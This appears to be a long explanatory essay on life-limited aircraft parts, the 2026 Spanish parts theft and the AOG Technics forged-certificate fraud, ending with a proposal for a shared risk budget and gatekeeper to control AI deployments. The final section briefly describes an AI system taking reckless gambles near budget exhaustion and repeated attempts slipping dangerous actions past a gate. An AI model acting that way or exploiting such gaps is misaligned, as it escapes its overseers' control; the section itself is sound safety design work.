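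Some commenters wanted the rule to cover only parts that had reached their limits. The FAA refused, partly because owners retire most parts a little early. Few owners will install a disk with 100 cycles left, because they would soon have to take the engine apart again. But if the owner sells that disk as scrap without its cycle count, a later buyer could fly it for thousands of cycles. The FAA also considered covering only parts that the remover did not intend to reuse. It decided that intent was too hard to establish and that the remover's plans would not bind the next owner. Both decisions seem right, since a narrower rule would have missed the parts most likely to lose their records.

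*Disposition of life-limited aircraft parts*, in the current Code of Federal Regulations, applies to anyone who removes a life-limited part from an aircraft, engine or propeller. That person must control the part by a method that deters anyone from installing it after it has reached its limit. The duty falls on both the mechanic and the company, whether or not they hold an FAA certificate. It does not apply to temporary removal during maintenance if the part goes back on the same aircraft, engine or propeller with its life status unchanged, and that product does not run while the part is off.

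The FAA's proposed rule would have required anyone who removed a part to "prevent" its installation past its life limit. Commenters worried that they would be liable for whatever a later owner did, so the agency changed the word to "deter". The person who removes the part must pass on the mark, tag or record when selling or transferring it, and the next installer must check that the part is airworthy.

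The next installer may need to know more than the part's current status. The FAA cites a tail rotor blade that fits two helicopter models with different life limits. Once a blade has flown on the model with the lower limit, that limit applies to it, so a later owner needs to know which models it has flown on.

The FAA estimated 625,000 removals a year at five minutes each. At $50 an hour, compliance would cost about $2.6 million a year, or roughly $4 per removal. One commenter thought 15 minutes was more realistic, which would raise the cost to about $12.50 per removal, still far less than the price of a disk.

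### The permitted methods and how they fail

The remover may choose any of these methods, or another that the FAA accepts:

| Method | What the remover does | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Record system | Keeps the part number, serial number and life used in a file, and updates it at each removal | Someone enters a false figure, or the part leaves without its record |
| Tag | Attaches the same details to the part | Someone removes or replaces the tag |
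| Marking | Writes or engraves the life used on the part | A temporary mark comes off, or a permanent one damages the part |
| Segregation | Records the part's details and stores it away from usable parts | Someone mixes up the parts or sells the stock |
| Mutilation | Damages the part beyond repair | Someone takes the part before the damage is done |

A commenter pointed out that a scrap dealer could remove a tag or a temporary mark. The FAA agreed and recommended, but did not require, that owners mutilate or permanently mark parts before sending them for scrap. An owner who loses a tag and can't establish the part's status by other means has to treat the part as unairworthy, though a dishonest owner can write a new tag instead.

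Permanent marks are harder to remove, but some parts are too small to mark or made of the wrong material for it, and a mark in the wrong place can weaken a part. The company that holds the design approval must therefore provide marking instructions on request or state that marking the part is unsafe. A part that shops remove many times may also run out of room for new marks.

Storing spent parts separately suits owners who think a life limit may rise. The FAA mentions new blade designs that start with a low limit and may receive a higher one as experience accumulates, and some airlines kept their retired CF6-6 fan disks in case the limit rose. But a stored disk is still intact, so this method keeps it out of service only while the company controls the storage.

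Proper mutilation keeps a spent part out of service without relying on the honesty of later owners. It must damage the part beyond repair, and badly enough that nobody could rework it to look airworthy. Several commenters wanted the FAA to require mutilation at the life limit. The FAA replied that it had no authority to make people destroy their property, and that Congress had listed methods besides mutilation. Some owners also wanted to keep spent parts as training aids.

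The U.S. Code bars the FAA from requiring marks on parts removed from aircraft before the rule took effect, so existing stocks of spent parts could stay unmarked.

Section 43.10 would have done little to stop Shanks. It deals well with parts that have no cycle count, but he supplied false counts, so his records would have appeared to comply.

### The 2026 theft in Spain

In late January 2026, somebody impersonated a contracted scrap company and diverted 12 containers of engine parts on their way to destruction. According to EASA's *Theft of Turbofan Engine Parts before Mutilation*, the parts had been formally declared non-airworthy but had not yet been mutilated, and three of the containers held critical or life-limited parts.

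The UK Civil Aviation Authority's notice *Theft of Turbofan Engine Parts before Mutilation* (2026) reports that those three containers held 625 parts with serial numbers. The shipment also included 9,740 parts without them. The parts came from CFM56, V2500, PW1100G and RB211 engines, which power airliners. The notices do not count the life-limited parts separately or explain how the impersonation worked.

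The owner had apparently chosen the most reliable of the methods in section 43.10, but had left the cutting to a contractor at the parts' destination. The FAA's 2002 advice to mutilate or permanently mark parts before they leave for scrap applies here. If the disks had been cut before shipping, a thief who diverted the container could have sold them only as metal.

In *EASA Warns Of More Engine Parts Fraud After Heist*, Derber (2026) says tight supply and high prices for legitimate parts are an incentive for this kind of crime. The thieves also took low-value parts such as bearings and seals.

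The Spanish regulator detected the diversion. It reported the theft to EASA on 17 March, according to the FAA's *Theft of Turbofan Engine Parts before Mutilation* (2026), or on 26 March, according to Transport Canada (2026). At least six weeks had passed by then. EASA published two lists, one for parts with serial numbers and one for parts without, and warned that the thieves might offer the parts on the open market. It advised owners, airlines and repair shops to search their aircraft and stock, quarantine any listed part and tell their regulator. The British notice adds that whoever finds an affected part should have it permanently mutilated or destroyed.

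Two Spanish police forces, the Policía Nacional and the Guardia Civil, are leading the investigation. The FAA's bulletin of 8 June mentions no arrests or recovered parts, and there seems to have been no public announcement of either since.

That bulletin warns that the stolen parts could be flown past their life limits and cause an uncontained engine failure. However, its recommendations are voluntary, because the FAA did not consider the theft an unsafe condition that warranted an airworthiness directive. None of the notices reports a stolen part in an engine, which may explain the decision. Still, requiring a search of records for 625 serial numbers would have been a modest demand.

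### What a list of serial numbers can stop

EASA's list works well when a seller leaves the true serial number on a part, because a buyer can compare the number with the list before paying. An airline can also check the disks already in its engines without taking anything apart, because the status sheets give their serial numbers. Singapore's regulator, CAAS, therefore asked companies in *Theft of Turbofan Engine Parts before Mutilation* (2026) to search their records as well as their stock. Searching the records matters because anyone who bought a stolen part in February would have found no warning.

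A list can also show when a stolen part is usable again. Thieves took an electronic engine control unit for an Airbus A320 from a warehouse in 2013, and EASA listed it by serial number. After the unit was found, an approved organisation recertified it and issued a new release certificate, and EASA withdrew the entry. A spent disk can't return to service this way, because no test or repair restores its used cycles.

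The list is much less useful for the 9,740 parts without serial numbers, which make up 94% of the stolen parts. A stolen seal has the same part number as every legitimate seal of that type, so the buyer has to judge the supplier and the paperwork instead.

A thief could also grind off a disk's serial number and engrave another. An inspector might notice the reworked surface, but the new number would not be on EASA's list. Whether anyone could still identify the disk from its records depends on where the new number came from:

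| New serial number | What could expose the disk |
|---|---|
| Invented | The engine maker has no record of making it |
| Copied from a disk in service | Two owners report the same disk |
| Copied from a scrapped disk that had life left | A record shows that someone destroyed the original |

A buyer can detect an invented serial number only by asking the manufacturer. A copied number is harder to catch because the manufacturer would confirm that it had made a disk with that number, and someone would then have to notice that the same number was on record in two places. For years, GE's files listed two disks with the United 232 disk's serial number, and investigators sorted them out only after the crash.

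A thief disguising a spent disk would do best to use the serial number of a scrapped one, because no other owner would be using it. Suppose a shop destroys a damaged disk after 4,000 of its 15,000 cycles. If nobody records the destruction, a thief could put its serial number on a spent disk with the same part number, which would then appear to have 11,000 cycles left. IATA's template makes this easier because it has no entry for scrapping. A public list of destroyed disks' serial numbers would help prevent this, provided someone witnessed each destruction.

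A thief who gives a disk a new number needs papers that match it, and may need papers even if the disk keeps its old number. Thieves in Britain who took parts for the JT8D, an older airliner engine, did not get the paperwork. EASA still treated the parts as unapproved because someone may have committed a crime in declaring them. In April 2026 a thief took an RB211 engine mount bracket from a repair shop in Burnley, England. According to EASA's *Theft of Non-Airworthy RR Engine Rear Mount, Support Bracket*, the shop still had all the original documents and had not issued a release certificate. Anyone who wanted to sell the bracket as airworthy would have had to forge one. EASA learned of the theft within two days.

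## AOG Technics: forged release certificates

From January 2019 to July 2023, AOG Technics, a small London parts broker, sold more than 60,000 aircraft engine parts with forged release certificates. Most were for the CFM56, which powers older Airbus A320s and Boeing 737s. CFM International, the engine's maker, was not aware of any forged documents for life-limited parts such as disks, FlightGlobal reported, and most of the parts AOG sold were bolts, nuts, washers, dampers, seals and bushings without serial numbers.

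The case matters for disks because their histories depend on the same kind of certificate, both at manufacture and after repairs. Anyone trying to sell the spent parts stolen in Spain in 2026 as airworthy would need forged certificates. AOG's customers accepted forgeries for four and a half years, until an airline happened to mention a certificate to the company named on it.

### The turbine blades

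Early news coverage made most of the parts sound more dangerous than they were. Bloomberg's *Crucial jet-engine blades among bogus parts supplied by UK firm* quoted an EASA statement that repair shops had reported AOG turbine blades without valid papers. Southwest Airlines then removed two low-pressure turbine blades from a Boeing 737 engine, according to Schlangenstein and Beene (2023).

In October 2023 CFM repeated that it had found no life-limited parts among the suspect ones. Insurance Journal reported this statement and added that newly released court filings showed at least three sales of low-pressure turbine blades. A reader could easily take the filings as proof that CFM was wrong.

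There is no contradiction, because CFM does not class these blades as life-limited parts, though the turbine blades of some other engines do have life limits. The engine casing has to contain a broken blade, but the blade can wreck the engine even if the casing holds, so EASA still had reason to worry.

### How Zamora made the certificates

AOG's owner and only director was Jose Alejandro Zamora Yrala. He had worked in aviation since 2011, and in 2015, the year he set up AOG, he was a sales manager at GA Telesis, a global parts and services company. The judge who sentenced him gives the fullest account of the fraud in *R v Jose Zamora Sentencing Remarks* (Picken, 2026).

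To issue a genuine certificate for a new part, an approved inspector checks the part and the entries on the form, then prints the form and puts it with the part. The form lists the issuing company, its approval number, the inspector's name, a description of the part, and a serial number if the rules require one. Each form has its own tracking number, and the issuer must keep a copy so that others can verify the details.

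Between January 2019 and March 2020, a logistics employee at TAP Air Portugal's maintenance division emailed Zamora copies of about 140 genuine certificates, under the subject line "certs". Zamora changed some of the details and sent the altered copies to customers along with parts of unverified origin.

In April 2020 Zamora started making his own certificates. A Spanish graphic designer sent him an editable version of a certificate from Safran, the French company that owns CFM jointly with GE, and the fonts he needed to fill it in. He could then produce a Safran certificate for any part he had to sell.

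He forged supporting papers too. Investigators found 93 memos of shipment purporting to show that AOG had bought parts directly from Safran, and at least 41 forms certifying parts or materials. Customers received emails and documents from a sales manager called Michael Klein, a quality director called David Stevens and several other people who seem not to have existed. The only people on AOG's payroll were Zamora, his then wife, her brother and the family's nanny.

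The sales broke down as follows:

| | All AOG sales, January 2019 to July 2023 | Sales with false certificates |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices | 276 | 211 |
| Customers | 67 | 50 |
| Parts | 65,014 | 60,234 |
| Value | £7.72 million | £6.9 million |

Investigators found 197 false certificates on Zamora's devices. One certificate can cover a whole batch of bolts, and Zamora sometimes reused one for several sales of the same type of part. *Surrey man jailed for selling £7m of counterfeit aircraft parts* (Burke, 2026) reports that he admitted forging more than 60,000 certificates, but that is roughly the number of parts.

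The parts have not been proven counterfeit either. The certificates were false, but nobody has established who made the parts or what condition they were in. Leggett's *Company director jailed over £7m airline parts fraud* quotes the Serious Fraud Office's case controller, who called it "almost impossible" to identify where the parts came from. Picken reasoned that AOG must have received them either without certificates or with certificates Zamora felt unable to use.

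Portuguese prosecutors have since offered an explanation that would fit the second possibility. They allege that three people in Portugal, including an employee of TAP's maintenance division, worked with a British citizen to take parts from the stocks of TAP and another airline, Hi Fly, between 2015 and 2023. The group allegedly sold the parts to repair companies and airlines with forged papers (Lusa, 2026). A part taken from an airline's stock might well have a genuine certificate, but a thief could hardly show it to a buyer if the related papers could be traced to the airline.

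TAP's maintenance division was one of the alleged buyers, so it may have paid AOG for its own parts. No court has yet ruled on these allegations. DCIAP, the Portuguese prosecution department handling the case, wants the three defendants to pay the state about €1.1 million, the amount it alleges they gained illegally.

### Why the buyers' checks passed

A buyer reading one of these certificates would have found little wrong, because an altered copy of a genuine form had the right layout and could keep the real approval number. Picken described the forgeries as "almost indistinguishable" from genuine certificates issued under European, American, British, Singaporean and Chinese rules.

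A certificate naming Safran as the issuer could match a memo of shipment showing that Safran had sold the parts to AOG, but the match didn't prove that either document was genuine, because Zamora had made both. Similarly, matching totals on a disk's status sheets don't confirm the count if each operator copied the previous operator's total.

AOG could also reuse a certificate with a fairly low risk of being caught. If five repair shops each bought seals from AOG and received the same certificate, each would file its own copy and have no reason to compare it with another shop's.

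Buyers could learn little from the parts themselves. Most had no serial number to check with the manufacturer, and if they were genuine parts from somebody's stock, they would have looked and measured as they should. They were also fairly cheap. Parts sold with a false certificate cost about £115 on average, and TAP paid an average of about £35 for those it bought with forged Safran or GE certificates. A shop is less likely to query the papers for a bag of washers than for a $100,000 disk.

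Zamora said in his plea that he had expected buyers to make further checks. The judge answered that buyers were entitled to assume an approved inspector had already verified the parts. The system is supposed to work that way, but a false certificate therefore weakens the later checks too. An inspector who receives a bolt with a Safran certificate will look for shipping damage and the right part number, and is unlikely to test the alloy.

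Resale made the parts look even safer. American Airlines never bought from AOG, but it ended up with AOG parts in 28 engines because it bought from suppliers that had. CFM reviewed all 587 of its outside suppliers and found four cases in which AOG parts had entered its own facilities. One was through its subsidiary CFM Materials, Insurance Journal reported, and in the other three CFM had bought from suppliers that did not know the papers were false. These purchases affected 16 engines.

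The engine's maker was in the best position to recognise a forged Safran certificate, because Safran had the originals. It apparently didn't compare the incoming forms with the originals, presumably because the parts were routine and it knew the suppliers.

### One question to Safran

TAP began buying from AOG in April 2022. From late February 2023, its engineers were discussing some low-pressure turbine dampers, small parts that reduce vibration, with CFM because they were unsure of the correct configuration. These dampers had come from the manufacturer, but around 21 June TAP mentioned that it had also received new ones from AOG, with a Safran certificate.

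CFM and Safran looked at the details and replied that the person named as the signatory was not an employee.

News reports differ from the judge's account. Leggett describes an engineer struggling to fit a part, and Burke describes a bolt that would not fit. The judge's account is more detailed and makes the discovery look luckier, because the conversation was about the manufacturer's dampers and AOG's came up in passing. If Zamora had put a real Safran inspector's name on that certificate, checking the name alone would not have revealed the forgery.

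TAP telephoned Zamora on 27 June. The next day "David Stevens" wrote that TAP must return the dampers so that his team could inspect them. TAP sensibly kept them in quarantine, because returning them would have given the forger the evidence. On 5 July CFM and Safran confirmed that the certificate and the memo of shipment were forgeries. TAP then sent Safran a list of everything it had bought from AOG, with the certificates, and a week later Safran confirmed that those certificates were forged too.

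By 19 July TAP had traced AOG parts to 52 engines it had maintained, including some that belonged to other airlines. The UK Civil Aviation Authority asked Zamora for an urgent meeting, and he replied that he was on holiday.

### Searching for the parts

The British and European regulators published notices on 4 August 2023, about six weeks after TAP's question. The FAA followed on 21 September, according to the Serious Fraud Office's *AOG Technics Ltd* (2024).

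EASA's *Aircraft Parts Distributed by AOG Technics* asked owners, airlines, repair shops and distributors to search their records for parts they had obtained from AOG "either directly or indirectly". For each part, they were to ask the organisation named on the certificate whether it had issued the form. If the organisation had not, they should quarantine the part, or replace it if it was already in an engine.

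Indirect purchases are hard to find. Suppose AOG sells 500 bolts to a second broker, which sells 200 of them to a repair shop, which puts 40 in an airline's engine. The airline has a record of the overhaul, and the shop has an invoice from the second broker and a certificate naming Safran. AOG's name may appear only on AOG's invoice to the second broker, unless that broker also passed on the forged memo of shipment. A search for "AOG Technics" in the shop's purchasing system could easily return no results.

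Because the bolts have no serial numbers, the shop can tell which engine received the 40 bolts only if it recorded the batch when it took them from the shelf. If it had mixed them in a bin with others of the same type, it would have to suspect every engine that received bolts from that bin.

CFM, GE and Safran sued AOG and Zamora because AOG's own files held the best list of sales. On 20 September 2023, Mr Justice Meade gave the defendants 14 days to disclose all sales of GE and CFM engine parts since 2015, according to Quadrant Chambers' *High Court orders disclosure of sales*. The order also covered the certificates and the names of the buyers and the parts' actual suppliers.

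The known scale of the fraud grew as the search went on:

| Date in 2023 | Affected engines | Forged documents found |
|---|---|---|
| Early September | 68 | 80 |
| 20 September | 96 | Not reported |
| 4 October | 126 | 95 |
| Late October | 145 | 180 |

The September figures for documents are from Fortune (2023). CFM announced the count of 126 engines on the day it received AOG's files, before it had finished analysing them, so CFM, its suppliers and the airlines must have found most of those engines through searches. *GE, Safran find bogus parts on more jet engines in AOG probe* (Air Freight News) gives the final figures, from after CFM had gone through the files.

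AOG's records nearly doubled the number of known forgeries but added only 19 engines, or 15%, to the list. Some of the newly discovered certificates may have covered parts that were still on shelves or in engines already listed. The owners of the 19 added engines might never have learned about the parts without the court order.

The 145 engines were fewer than 1% of the 22,600 CFM56s in service. By late October operators had removed more than half of the 145 from service. Broderick (2026) reports in *AOG Technics Fraudster Gets Prison Sentence* that nobody has linked an in-flight problem to the parts. That is mildly reassuring, as some of the parts may have been flying since 2019, but it doesn't show how long they would have lasted.

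### The losses and the sentence

The Serious Fraud Office put the losses at £39.3 million. This covers only the companies that supplied figures, which accounted for £4.38 million of AOG's sales, so their losses were about nine times the price of the parts. The total excludes lost future business. Zamora's lawyer suggested that it might count some losses twice, for example by including both the lease of a replacement aircraft and the profit lost while the original was grounded.

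American Airlines suffered the largest share, about £23 million according to Carrier Management. Picken gives the airline's costs in dollars:

| American Airlines' costs | US$ million |
|---|---|
| Leasing 23 replacement engines | 15.9 |
| Labour and materials for repairs | 11.8 |
| Taking engines off aircraft | 1.0 |
| Lost profits | 0.4 |
| Shipping engines | 0.1 |
| Total | 29.2 |

New bolts and seals accounted for very little of this. A new washer costs almost nothing, but to replace a suspect one deep inside an engine, a shop has to take the engine apart, and the airline needs another engine in the meantime. TAP lost about €6.6 million, including €3 million from work it turned away while its shop dealt with AOG's parts. Ethiopian Airlines lost $5.73 million and GE $3.8 million.

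Police arrested Zamora at his home in Surrey on 6 December 2023. In a prepared statement he admitted responsibility for the false certificates. His phone's browsing history included a search on whether it is possible to hide edits to a PDF.

Zamora pleaded guilty on 1 December 2025 to fraudulent trading, which has a maximum sentence of ten years. On 23 February 2026 the judge reduced a seven-year sentence by a third for the early plea, to four years and eight months. The judge also banned him from running a company for eight years and called the fraud "a more or less complete undermining" of the rules that protect air travellers. The Serious Fraud Office's *SFO secures 4-year prison sentence for aircraft parts fraud* says that Zamora's operation "risked public safety on a global scale", although the judge held that nobody could know whether the parts were safe. Proceedings to recover the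 money continued after the sentence.

### The industry's remedies

After the fraud came to light, Airbus, Boeing, GE, Safran, the repair company StandardAero and three American airlines formed the Aviation Supply Chain Integrity Coalition. It published 13 recommendations in October 2024. GE Aerospace's *Coalition Delivers Report to Help Prevent Future Unapproved Parts* (2024) groups them under stronger accreditation of sellers, digital documents and signatures, and better tracing of parts.

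Five of the recommendations were meant to be in place within two years. In September 2025 the coalition reported on progress, using a survey of its members and other companies. The figures are in GE Aerospace's *Aviation Coalition Report Shows Progress Implementing Recommendations to Prevent Unapproved Parts* (2025):

| Measure | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Use suppliers that meet voluntary accreditation standards | 90% |
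| Have improved training or are doing so | Nearly 90% |
| Have taken action to move toward digital certificates or similar tools | 70% |
| Intend to do so in the coming years | 30% |

These figures are less impressive than they look. A company can use accredited suppliers and still buy from unaccredited ones, and "taken action to move toward" could mean anything from a pilot project to full adoption. Companies that join or answer a survey about parts fraud are also likely to be more careful than the rest of the market.

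An accreditation audit might have caught AOG if the auditor had visited and asked to meet the quality director. The coalition reported that accreditors were starting to check people's competence as well as their records, which should make it harder to pass off invented staff as real. But accrediting the last seller does little to catch fraud by an earlier one. The suppliers that sold AOG's parts to CFM were honest and might have passed an audit of their staff and records.

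The simplest remedy is to ask the supposed issuer, as TAP did. At an hour per query, checking AOG's 211 fraudulent invoices would have taken one person about five weeks. But buyers didn't know which invoices were fraudulent, so they would have had to ask about every purchase from every broker, and Safran would have had to answer them all. To be practical, the check has to be automatic.

GE planned to give its repair shops a tool that verifies the identity, employment and authority of whoever signed a certificate. The tool would have caught the damper certificate, whose signatory was not a Safran employee. A forged certificate bearing a real inspector's name could still pass, unless the tool also confirmed that the inspector had signed that particular form.

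Digital certificates could provide that confirmation. IATA (2024) notes that FAA and EASA rules already allow electronic release certificates and that technical standards exist for them. Adoption has lagged, and in late 2026 Aviation Week's *Working Groups Advance Parts Integrity Work* reported that the coalition's working groups were still pushing for it, along with better accreditation and traceability.

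### What a digital signature proves

An issuer makes a digital signature with a secret number called a private key, whereas anyone can paste a picture of a handwritten signature into a PDF. The issuer also publishes a matching public key. To sign a certificate, the issuer's software reduces the file to a short code called a hash, which changes completely if anyone alters even one character. The software then uses the private key to calculate a signature from the hash.

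The buyer's software recalculates the hash from the file it received and uses the public key to check that hash against the signature. If somebody has changed the part number, the check fails. A forger without the private key can't make a new signature that passes.

The buyer also needs a reliable way to find out who owns the public key. Zamora could have created his own pair of keys and labelled them "Safran". A trusted body, such as a regulator or an industry registry, therefore has to confirm that a key belongs to Safran, and withdraw it if someone steals the matching private key or the inspector leaves.

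With that in place, a valid signature proves who issued the form and that nobody has altered it since. This would have defeated most of what Zamora did, but other kinds of fraud and error would remain:

| What happens | Does the signature check catch it? |
|---|---|
| A broker edits a genuine certificate | Yes |
| A broker creates a certificate in Safran's name | Yes, if the buyer checks whose key signed it |
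| A broker sends an unaltered certificate with different parts | No |
| An approved shop signs a false or mistaken statement | No |

The third case is serious because a digital file is easy to copy perfectly. Suppose Safran signs a certificate for 500 bolts. A broker sells 300 to one shop and 200 to another, and gives each a copy of the file, which is a normal way to split a batch. The broker then buys 400 bolts of unknown origin and sells them to a third shop with the same file. All three copies pass the check, although the broker has sold 900 bolts on a certificate for 500.

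To catch this, someone has to record every sale of bolts under each certificate and keep a running total. The third shop could then see that all the bolts covered by the certificate had been sold. A dishonest broker could still sell the unknown bolts first and keep the genuine ones, because nothing on a plain bolt connects it to the certificate.

A disk is easier to connect to its certificate because both have a serial number. The buyer can compare the number on the metal with the one on the signed form and ask the engine maker about it. But if a thief marks a spent disk with a scrapped disk's serial number, the signature on the scrapped disk's certificate will still be valid. The signature protects only the number in the file, so somebody has to inspect the metal to find out whether the number on it is original.

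A signature also cannot make the contents true. Eugene Shanks, the owner of Fliteline, could have signed his false figures with his own valid key. The signature would have helped investigators afterwards by identifying the records he had signed. Similarly, if an authorised inspector signs a form with a mistyped cycle count, every later buyer will receive the wrong figure with a valid signature.

During the changeover, a forger can also just send an unsigned PDF. As long as buyers accept these from companies that normally sign, the signatures on other certificates don't protect them. Once Safran signs all of its certificates, buyers can refuse unsigned ones for new Safran parts. They can't do the same for a disk made in 1998, whose birth document is on paper. Someone can scan the paper and sign the scan, but the signature proves only who scanned it and that the image hasn't changed since.

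A disk's cycle count also depends on records other than the release certificate, above all the on-off log. If airlines signed each entry in the log, a buyer could confirm who wrote it. But a seller could still hide two years of heavy use by deleting the entries for that period, because the remaining signatures would be valid. To catch this, the buyer would have to notice the gap between a removal and the next installation and ask where the disk had been.

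## One action budget shared by many AI deployments

A life limit caps the total use of a single engine part. An action budget would similarly cap the total risk an AI system may accumulate before it has to stop or a person has to review it. The budget would apply to systems that act on the world, for example by making payments, changing databases or running machinery.

The budget needs a gatekeeper that checks every proposed action by calculating an upper bound on the chance that the action will cause serious harm. If the bound fits within the remaining budget, the gatekeeper allows the action and subtracts the bound, whether or not any harm follows. An airline counts each flight against a disk's cycle limit in the same way.

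The hard part is keeping one count, because a disk is in one engine at a time but an AI model can run in thousands of places at once. Each running installation is called a deployment and has its own operator, tools and logs.

### Adding up small risks

Suppose the gatekeeper approves *n* actions, and pᵢ is its bound for action *i*. The chance that at least one of them causes serious harm is at most the sum of the bounds:

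P(harm) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ = Σpᵢ

Mathematicians call this the union bound. It holds even if the harms are related. With a budget of 0.001 and a bound of 10⁻⁷ (one in ten million) per action, the system may take 0.001 / 10⁻⁷ = 10,000 actions.

For rare harms, the sum is close to the exact answer. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) gives a formula for the longest run that keeps the chance of losing control below a chosen level. With the same figures, and no other way for the run to end, the formula allows 10,005 actions, five more than the sum does. The difference matters little, because the formula assumes that the risk is the same at every step.

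Each pᵢ has to hold given all earlier actions. Deleting a database table may carry a risk of 10⁻⁷ while a backup exists. If an earlier action switched the backups off, the same deletion might carry a risk of 10⁻³, which is the whole budget. *CORA* (2026), a safety gate for AI systems that operate phone apps, controls the average harm per step. That is a reasonable way to set a gate, but the average can't serve as pᵢ because it mixes deletions with and without a backup, and a particular system may have no backup left.

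A shared total is not enough, because actions by different deployments can do more harm in combination. The gatekeeper also needs to know what the other deployments have done, or assume the worst about them. For example, one deployment may switch off the backups and another may delete the table. Or each of 40 deployments may restart one server, which is harmless on its own but takes down the whole service if they all do it together.

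The bounds may be wrong. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) describe a gatekeeper that considers every theory of the world the data still make plausible and takes the highest chance of harm that any of them gives. They prove that this bound holds for all actions at once with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ allows for the chance that the true theory drops out of the plausible set. The overall limit is then δ + Σpᵢ. If δ is 0.01, the limit is 0.011, and the budget of 0.001 accounts for less than a tenth of it.

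A budget may also change how an AI system behaves. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) analyses systems that must stop when a resource runs out. Such a system has limited liability, meaning it can't lose more than it has left. Near the end, a reckless gamble may therefore bring a gain on average. The gatekeeper's bounds must allow for this incentive, or the operator should hide the remaining balance from the system.

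### Who proposes a budget, and whether anyone runs one

Much of the groundwork comes from research on guaranteed safe AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes combining a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that checks the AI system against both. One of the strongest verifiers it describes gives a sound upper bound on the probability that the system breaks the specification. An action budget would add up bounds like this.

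Several related designs check each action separately, which does not limit the total risk. In the experiment by Bengio and colleagues, an AI system plays a simulated slot machine that explodes if the reward is too high. The game lasts up to 25 turns, and a gatekeeper rejects any action whose chance of causing an explosion exceeds a threshold. When the threshold was 0.1, the machine exploded often even if the gatekeeper knew the true probabilities. This is expected, since 25 actions that each have a 0.1 chance of causing an explosion give a 93% chance of at least one.

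In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) set one threshold for each answer an AI system releases and another for the extra risk from the whole deployment. But the second threshold defines which trained models count as dangerous. The gatekeeper compares each answer only with the first threshold and keeps no running total of risk. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) keeps a running total of cost but checks risk one action at a time.

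*CENTRY* (2026) has a true risk budget, but divides it among datasets, hardware and models instead of deducting the risk of each action. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) comes closer by comparing the estimated risk of each step in a task with the remaining budget. If the step would exceed the budget, the software undoes it, blocks that action and tries another. But repeated attempts add risk. If the estimate is badly wrong for one dangerous action in 1,000, a system that proposes 100 different dangerous actions has nearly a 10% chance of getting one through.

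The closest thing to a working action budget comes from Hao-Hsuan Chen, an insurance researcher in Taiwan. *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) treats each action as a small insured risk. Chen's software calculates a reserve that should cover any loss from the action and deducts it from the budget. If the balance is too low, the software substitutes a safer action, such as drafting a refund for a person to approve.

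Chen tested this on database changes, customer refunds, and recorded retail and airline tasks. To release half of the authority the AI systems requested, the software needed a budget of 289 units in one setting and 6,457 in another. In a live test with three AI models and a real database, the software prevented all losses at a low budget, but this is less impressive because it blocks most risky actions at that level.

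His budget measures possible losses rather than the chance of a catastrophe, and some actions, such as refunds below a fixed cap, do not count against it. The software should detect one large refund split into five small ones, but a thousand unrelated small refunds would leave the balance unchanged. Aviation is stricter, since operators must record the use of even a life-limited part that would outlast any aircraft.

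No company appears to have announced a running budget that caps the total chance of serious harm across its AI deployments. Chen's tests are experiments, and the other designs are research proposals.

### Whether anyone could justify 10⁻⁷

One obstacle is that certifying a low harm rate can take millions of test runs. *agent-risk* (2026), a paper on assessing AI systems after a change, gives a minimum for the average number of runs needed. If a tester wants at most a 5% chance of approving a system whose harm rate is above 10⁻⁷, and at least a 95% chance of approving one that never does harm, that minimum is about 26 million runs.

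Even an average bound of 10⁻⁷ per action may be too high. At that rate, a budget of 0.001 covers 10,000 actions, which 40 deployments taking 1,000 actions a day each would use up in six hours. For the budget to last a year, the average bound would have to be about 7 × 10⁻¹¹, and the same test would require some 39 billion runs.

A mathematical proof could replace most of the testing, and for some actions it could reduce pᵢ to zero. But the proof is only as reliable as its model of the world. In an example from Dalrymple and colleagues, the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, so a system proved safe in that model stays safe for *n* steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 10⁻⁷, the probability of failure over 10,000 steps could be as high as about 0.001, which is again the whole budget.

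This makes a single budget for every action unrealistic for now. One may be practical for a small class of dangerous actions, such as deleting backups or changing a power station's settings, if a separate barrier reliably keeps the system from doing anything comparable without approval.

### Forty deployments and one count

Suppose the shared count stands at 9,900 of the 10,000 permitted actions. Forty deployments read it at the same moment, find 100 actions left, and each take 100. The true count is now 9,900 + 40 × 100 = 13,900, and the total risk is 0.00139 instead of 0.001. Every deployment followed its instructions and read a correct count.

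Chen prevents this with a ledger that checks the balance and deducts the charge in one indivisible step, so the balance already reflects each request when the next one arrives. However, every action has to wait for the ledger, and every deployment has to stop if the connection fails.

The alternative is to reserve allowances in advance. The ledger gives each of the 40 deployments 250 actions and immediately records all 10,000 as used. Each deployment then counts down its own 250 without checking the ledger again. The total can't exceed 10,000, however the actions overlap.

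If a deployment crashes and loses its log, it may have taken anywhere from 0 to 250 actions. The ledger should count all 250 as used, which is also the safe way to treat a gap in a disk's records. The rule also helps because a deployment that seems to have crashed may only have lost its connection. If its allowance went to another deployment, both could use it.

Smaller reservations waste less but need more requests:

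| Actions per reservation | Requests for 10,000 actions | Most that one crash can waste |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 1 |
| 25 | 400 | 25 |
| 250 | 40 | 250 |

Large reservations also leave busy deployments short while idle ones hold allowances they aren't using. An operator could start with reservations of 250 and switch to 25 as the budget runs down.

If actions carry different risks, the reservation should be an amount of risk instead of a number of actions. For example, 250 actions with a risk of 10⁻⁷ each add up to 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, which a deployment could instead use for a single riskier action.

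A deployment that shuts down normally might return its unused allowance, provided its log is reliable. Actions that turned out to be harmless must still count against the allowance, just as an uneventful flight still counts toward a disk's cycle limit. Otherwise the deployment could keep taking small risks forever, and the budget would shrink only after something had gone wrong.

### Privacy filters

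Researchers in data privacy already use cumulative budgets. Differential privacy adds random noise to answers about a database so that one person's data can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε. A smaller ε gives stronger privacy. Each further answer reveals a little more, and in the simplest calculation the total privacy loss is the sum of the ε values.

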